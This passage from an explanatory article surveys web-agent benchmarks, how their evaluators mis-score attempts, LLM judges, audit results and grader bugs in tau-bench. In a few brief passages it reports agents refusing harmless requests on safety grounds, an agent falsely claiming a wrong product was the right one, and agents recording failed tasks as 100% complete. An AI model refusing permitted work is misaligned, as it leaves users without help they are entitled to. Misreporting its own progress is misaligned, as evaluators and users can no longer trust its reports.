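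Zhang and colleagues take ClawBench's low scores as evidence that success on established benchmarks doesn't carry over to everyday tasks on live sites. They may be right, but its tasks also differ, involving long forms and personal documents, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to live sites alone. In Kara and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored more than three times as high on WebVoyager's live sites as on WebArena's copies, but the tasks, agent software and scoring also differed.

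Even the ranking of models can change from one benchmark to another. Zhang and colleagues tested four of the models that Yin and colleagues used. Of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score on BreakingWeb's unchanged sites and the highest on ClawBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.1% on BreakingWeb's unchanged sites and 9.8% on ClawBench, while GPT-5.4 scored 61.3% and 6.5%.

GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 browser calls per ClawBench task and ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. Zhang and colleagues report that agents sometimes refused harmless requests on safety grounds, and that six of the eight models often stopped at the final confirmation, which ClawBench counts as failure. A user who hasn't yet approved the purchase might prefer an agent that stops there, so the benchmark partly measures an agent's willingness to confirm.

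### The options side by side

The first row is a plain database benchmark, for comparison. The cost figures come from different years and cover different things, so they give only a rough idea.

| Source of facts | Realism | Repeatability | Main cost | Purchases and other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, as in TravelPlanner | no pages to find, read or operate | exact | low, since a script can generate or alter the data | safe on a copy, though TravelPlanner only reads |
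| Live sites, reading only, as in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web | high, including barriers and drift | poor | judging attempts and replacing outdated tasks | mostly avoided |
| Live sites with the last request blocked, as in ClawBench | high until the last step | poor, but recordings allow later checks | a human run for every task, plus $7.51 per attempt with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | safe if a single request completes the task |
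| Installed open-source sites, as in WebArena | working sites without anti-bot barriers | good if testers reset them | installation and storage, with 89 GB for Wikipedia alone | real changes that testers can undo |
| Replicas of commercial sites, as in REAL | familiar designs, but already signed in and without CAPTCHAs | good, with fixed data and dates | building each site | safe, since changes stay in the browser |
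| Frozen collection, as in VeriTrip | real documents and photos, but nothing to operate | exact for the documents | checking about 74,000 facts by hand | impossible |

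## How attempts are scored, and how often the score is wrong

Resetting a site lets testers repeat a run on the same pages, but the same scoring mistake can recur. The evaluator, which decides whether each attempt passed, may be a program, a language model or a person. It can mark a correct attempt as failed (a false negative) or accept a failed attempt (a false pass).

### Comparing two databases

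Scoring is simplest when a task's outcome is a change to a database. In the airline tasks of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer and the agent changes flight reservations by calling functions. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, explains how the benchmark scores a conversation:

1. The conversation ends when the agent calls a closing function, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal.
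2. The scoring program restores the original data and carries out a reference list of correct actions.
3. It compares the resulting database, D*, with the one the agent left, D. The attempt passes if D = D* and the agent's messages contain any information that the task requires.

Suppose a customer wants to move from a morning flight to an evening one. The agent can look up flights in any order and write messages of any length, because the scoring program checks only whether the reservation has the right flight, passenger and payment.

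An agent that does nothing passes this comparison when a task requires no change to the database, because D still equals D*. Liu cites an earlier finding that tau-bench counts empty responses as successes.

The reference actions can also be wrong. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and shop tasks in which the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several cards on file. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton, keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in its cleaned version, described in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The other 24 had problems such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous requests, or past dates that made the requested action impossible.

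### What makes pages harder to score

Many web tasks require the agent to answer a question in free text. "10:00", "10 am" and "the first free slot is at ten" all mean the same, but a program that compares characters treats them as different. Agents can also succeed in ways the designer didn't foresee, such as buying a different product that fits the request equally well.

Sometimes only the screen shows whether an agent's action worked. An agent's log may record a click on a price filter, for example, but the tester needs a screenshot to see whether the filter took effect. The tester can't check this in a live site's database, which only the owner can access, but can do so on a self-hosted site if the designer has written a check for it.

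### WebArena's checks

WebArena combines several checks, which WebChoreArena (Miyai et al.) reuses and describes. The last column gives one way each check could fail.

| Check | What it tests | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the answer is identical to the reference | rejects a correct answer with extra words |
| Must include | the reference appears somewhere in the answer | accepts an answer that also contains something false |
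| Fuzzy match | a language model thinks the answer and the reference mean the same | the model misjudges the wording |
| URL match | the agent finished at the expected web address | rejects the same content at another address |
| Page state | chosen elements on the page contain the expected values | breaks if the element moves |

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that is scored as a failure. The user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. If the agent replies in a sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, it fails, because the answer has to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

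The must-include check can make the opposite mistake and pass a wrong answer. Suppose an agent has to say which of the museum's slots is free, and the reference answer is "10:00". An agent that replies "10:00 and 10:30 are both free" passes, even though the 10:30 slot has sold out. A check that leaves out a requirement can also accept a bad answer, and WorldTravel's checks apparently leave out journey times.

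WebArena uses the lenient check much more often than the strict one. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) counted 176 must-include tasks and 45 exact-match tasks. They work for H Company, which develops the Surfer 2 agent, so they were evaluating their own company's product. In their tests, they replaced both checks with a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected 71 tasks, including one whose reference answer was 24 orders instead of 21. Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with the corrected tasks and 67.4% without them. Both scores depend on the new judges, so neither is comparable with a score from the original evaluator.

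Miyai and colleagues looked for faults in 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed. They found incorrect or ambiguous annotations in 75 tasks and evaluation problems in another 59. Those 134 tasks are about a fifth of the 684 they considered, so they estimate that scores would level off at around 80%. They didn't review the tasks that at least one agent had passed, so they couldn't have found any false passes.

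### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami and colleagues, 2025) keeps WebArena's sites but revises its tasks and scoring. The team audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. The biggest change is that the agent has to give its final answer as a structured record, in a format that ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation describes. The answer about the national park might look like this:

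```
{"task_type": "RETRIEVE", "status": "SUCCESS",
 "retrieved_data": ["Acadia National Park"],
 "error_details": null}
```

The agent can no longer fail by wrapping the right answer in a sentence, and it can't pass by listing several answers when the task asks for one. The program converts each value to a standard form for its expected type, such as a date or a number, before comparing it with the reference. For an impossible task, the agent can return a status such as `NOT_FOUND_ERROR`.

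For tasks that change something on a site, the new evaluator checks the site's stored data and the browser's requests, whereas the old one checked text on the page. A site redesign is therefore less likely to break the new evaluator. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* adds that testers can score an attempt from a recording of its network traffic, without running the websites again.

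The new version also drops the language model from the scoring. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the team either specified the answer's format or reworded the request so that a program could check the answer. This makes scores more repeatable but probably makes the tasks less realistic, since people rarely ask for train times in a prescribed data format. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble producing answers in these formats, but a small model might still find the right fact and lose the point for formatting it incorrectly.

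The answer now has labelled fields, like a database record, but the agent still has to find the facts on ordinary pages. This is a good compromise for a navigation benchmark, but it doesn't ensure that the sites stay available. When Kim and colleagues used WebArena Verified in October 2026, they could run only 789 of the 812 tasks because they couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 needed.

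### An audit of 150 recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an audit published in July, gives a rough idea of how often a failing score is wrong. It covers 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failed. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed every attempt from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those the models disagreed on.

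| Benchmark | What the evaluator checks | Recorded failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | answer, URL and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | answer, URL, page state and images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | answer found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | database records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
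| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | final state of files and programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The WorkArena result is the most useful one for a benchmark designer because it shows that a task can put its facts on webpages and still be scored against a database. Agents use ServiceNow's webpages, and the evaluator checks the underlying database records.

The samples are very small. WebArena's 5 errors among 23 failures are compatible with a true error rate of about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's 0 errors among 24 failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. If both benchmarks had the same error rate, all five errors would occur in the WebArena sample only about 2% of the time, so there is probably some real difference. But the tasks differ too, and database checks may explain little of it. OSWorld also checks stored data, and its evaluator wrongly rejected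 eight solutions because it didn't recognise valid alternatives. A state check works well only if it accepts every correct final state, which is easier to ensure when the task is to fill in a form with given values.

In AssistantBench, the problem came from the live web. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. Lù and colleagues, who collected these attempts, had switched the benchmark to DuckDuckGo because the original search engine blocked automated browsers. Some of the five broken tasks may therefore be due to this switch as well as to the benchmark.

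### Why the other attempts failed

The auditors classed 122 of the 150 attempts as genuine failures and looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each. In the largest group, 36 attempts (29.5%), the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". In another 20 attempts, the agent got stuck in a plan that wasn't working, and in 18 it broke the task's instructions. Only nine attempts failed mainly because the agent picked the wrong control or the wrong spot on the screen.

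These categories are less reliable than the verdicts because the two models agreed only moderately on the causes, though repetition is easy to recognise.

The audit also tested how much reviewers need the screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. A reviewer with only the text log would therefore have overestimated the accuracy of the benchmarks' evaluators.

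Even with screenshots, reviewers disagree about how often the score is wrong. On the 104 attempts they all reviewed, their estimates ranged from 7.7% (Claude) to 20.2% (one of the human groups). This set deliberately includes the hard cases, so reviewers probably agree more on ordinary ones.

The audit covered only attempts recorded as failures, so it doesn't measure false passes. Its 15.3% figure is a share of those failures, not of all scores.

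### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a language model used as an evaluator, needs no special rule for each task and can accept an unexpected solution. Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges on 1,302 attempts by four models across five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the attempts as successes or failures. On the attempts that a second expert also labelled, the two agreed 89.3% of the time, so the human verdicts aren't perfect either.

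The study scores evaluators on precision, the share of accepted attempts that were correct, and recall, the share of correct attempts that the evaluator accepted. False passes lower precision, and false negatives lower recall.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
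| Qwen2.5-VL, given the final accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the attempts they accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own checks had the opposite problem and missed almost half of the successes. On WebArena, this gave three quite different sets of success rates for the same attempts:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's checks |
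|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge and the checks both scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored it nine points below GPT-4o. With about 78 attempts per agent, the experts' ranking could be partly due to chance, but the disagreement between the three evaluators is not, because they all scored the same attempts.

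The judges often accepted the agent's own account of its work. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. Qwen2.5-VL opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, an agent put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it, but the judge recorded a purchase.

Those judges used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may be much better. In the July audit, for example, the two models that reviewed the 150 failures agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, although that doesn't show the verdicts were right. Lù and colleagues didn't test WebJudge, the judge developed for Online-Mind2Web, so their figures don't apply to that benchmark's scores.

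It is easier for a language model to decide whether a short answer means the same as a reference answer than to judge a whole attempt from dozens of screenshots with no reference. Miyai and colleagues use a model only for such comparisons, on 24 of their tasks. People agreed with 70 of its 72 decisions. In the other two, the model had rejected a common abbreviation of a product's name.

Averaging several judges reduces random error but not errors they share. To score Surfer 2 on WebVoyager, Andreux and colleagues had three GPT-4o judges vote after viewing the last five screenshots. The agent scored 97.1%, compared with 93.9% for the previous best. Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of LLM-based evaluation at 5–10%, so a 3-point lead could easily come from the judging. Surfer 2 also has its own GPT-4.1 judge, which sends answers back for more work until it accepts them. If GPT-4.1 and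 GPT-4o miss the same errors, this could help the agent pass the final evaluation without completing more tasks.

### What a measured 60% could mean

Suppose an agent scores 60% on WebArena. Let m be the measured pass rate, a the share of passes that are wrong and b the share of failures that are wrong. The true rate is

m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b.

With the July audit's figure of 21.7% for b, and assuming that no passes are wrong, this gives

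0.60 + 0.40 × 0.217 ≈ 0.69.

The agent's true rate would be about 69%. The uncertainty from having only 23 attempts stretches this to somewhere between 64% and 77%.

But some passes probably are wrong. In Lù and colleagues' data, the precision of WebArena's own checks was 79.0%. Their published percentages correspond to 81 recorded passes, of which the experts rejected 17, and 229 recorded failures, of which the experts accepted 55. This second figure is 24%, close to the July audit's 21.7%, though the two aren't independent because the audit's WebArena sample came from the same collection. If 21% of passes are wrong, the calculation becomes

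0.60 × 0.79 + 0.40 × 0.217 ≈ 0.56.

The correction now lowers the score. The weak agents in the study failed so often that false negatives mattered more than false positives. At a score of 60%, passes outnumber failures, so false positives can outweigh false negatives.

Error rates depend on the agent, so neither 69% nor 56% is a good estimate for a current one. WebArena's checks accepted only 64 of the 119 attempts that the experts considered correct, or 54%. If the checks accepted the same share of every agent's correct attempts, a perfect agent would score 54%, yet Lù and Reddy report multi-agent systems scoring above 70%. Newer agents must be giving answers in forms that the checks accept, perhaps because their developers tuned them on the benchmark. To correct an agent's score, a tester has to review a sample of that agent's own passes and failures.

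### GPT-5.5 and WebArena's original evaluator

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, and had people review every attempt that the original evaluator rejected. They tested four setups, all of which gave the agent a running memory of its progress. Two also gave it a written guide to the site.

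| Setup | Step limit | Passed originally | Passed after review | Share of failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 | 58 | 8% |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 | 61 | 10% |
| Memory | 25 | 43 | 57 | 11% |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 | 63 | 11% |

The review added between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points to the score. The share of overturned failures is about half what the July audit found for WebArena, which could reflect the newer model, a stricter review or the small sample in July. Reviewers changed a verdict only when the page or the recorded state supported the change, and they ignored claims in the agent's memory. They didn't review the passes, so their corrections could only raise the score.

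Scoring errors could also have led a developer to wrongly conclude that extra steps harmed the agent. With memory alone, the agent appeared to complete six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 steps to 25. After the review, the difference was one task. Even the original difference might have been chance, because each setup had only one attempt per task.

In one of the rejected attempts, GPT-5.5 had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It calculated about 3 hours and 24 minutes, then wrote its final action in an invalid format, and the harness recorded an error. Whether this should count as a success depends on what the benchmark is for, since the agent had the answer but a real user might never have received it.

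Gan and colleagues also looked at why 102 attempts with the guide and a 25-step limit really failed. As in the July audit, repetition was the biggest problem. Thirty-two of the agents mostly scrolled up and down without learning anything new. In seven of the 102 attempts, the agent had recorded in memory that the task was 100% complete. Of the 40 attempts that ran out of steps and that the reviewers could analyse, none was complete. A judge that relied on the agent's memory would have accepted some of these failures.

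### When the grader doesn't run

Using a database does not guarantee reliable scores. In November 2026, Liu recalculated published results for tau-bench and its successor, tau2-bench, and found serious errors. The method of comparing databases was sound, but the software around it sometimes skipped the comparison or used the wrong data.

HAL tested nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks with two agents, one built for the benchmark and one general-purpose. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower. In about half of its attempts, it said goodbye to the customer and exited without triggering the official end of the conversation, so the grader never ran and the leaderboard recorded a failure. The specialised agent did this in 2% of its attempts.

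Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule. The general agent's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, where doing nothing is enough to pass. On tasks that do require a change, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. In 23 attempts at these tasks, the agent had made the necessary change and still got a zero.

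The records of what agents did were also unreliable. To score an attempt, tau-bench carries out the reference actions in the same environment, and HAL saved these alongside the agent's own actions. The reference actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of those, the agent had called no functions, but the record contained the complete correct sequence. Anyone who studied those records, or trained a model on them, would have mistaken the reference actions for the agent's.

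HAL's cost figures had a similar fault. In 70 of 134 runs across several benchmarks, the software counted every model call twice. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The costs for other runs were correct, so the errors could change which agent looked like better value.

The largest error was in tau2-bench. In this version, according to Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, the customer can act too, for example by restarting a phone. The benchmark also has a solo mode, in which the agent does everything. Liu rescored old telecom attempts with the benchmark's own command and newer software. The command detects solo mode by the agent's name, which was slightly different in four files, so it rebuilt the environment without the customer's functions. The recorded actions that needed those functions failed, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command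 printed warnings, but it finished normally and produced a believable pass rate.

Correcting a scoring error can change a leaderboard's rankings. After tau2-bench's developers fixed and announced an error in how its banking tasks were scored, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to joint fifth without being rerun.

Liu looked at only two leaderboards, so the results don't show how common such faults are or whether page-based benchmarks have more of them. The same faults could occur on page-based benchmarks, since a web agent can also stop in a way the scoring software doesn't expect. Liu recommends reporting every score with the share of attempts the grader processed. A reader who saw "30%, half of attempts graded" would have known not to trust the 13-point gap.

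The database did make the mistakes easier to repair. Liu could restore the starting data, replay each agent's actions and compute a new score without rerunning the agents. On a live website, the prices and free slots from the original attempt would be gone. WebArena Verified's saved network recordings give page-based tests some of the same protection, as long as they contain everything a corrected evaluator needs. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three faults on their leaderboard within five weeks and posted warnings, but in early November the leaderboard still showed the old scores and costs.
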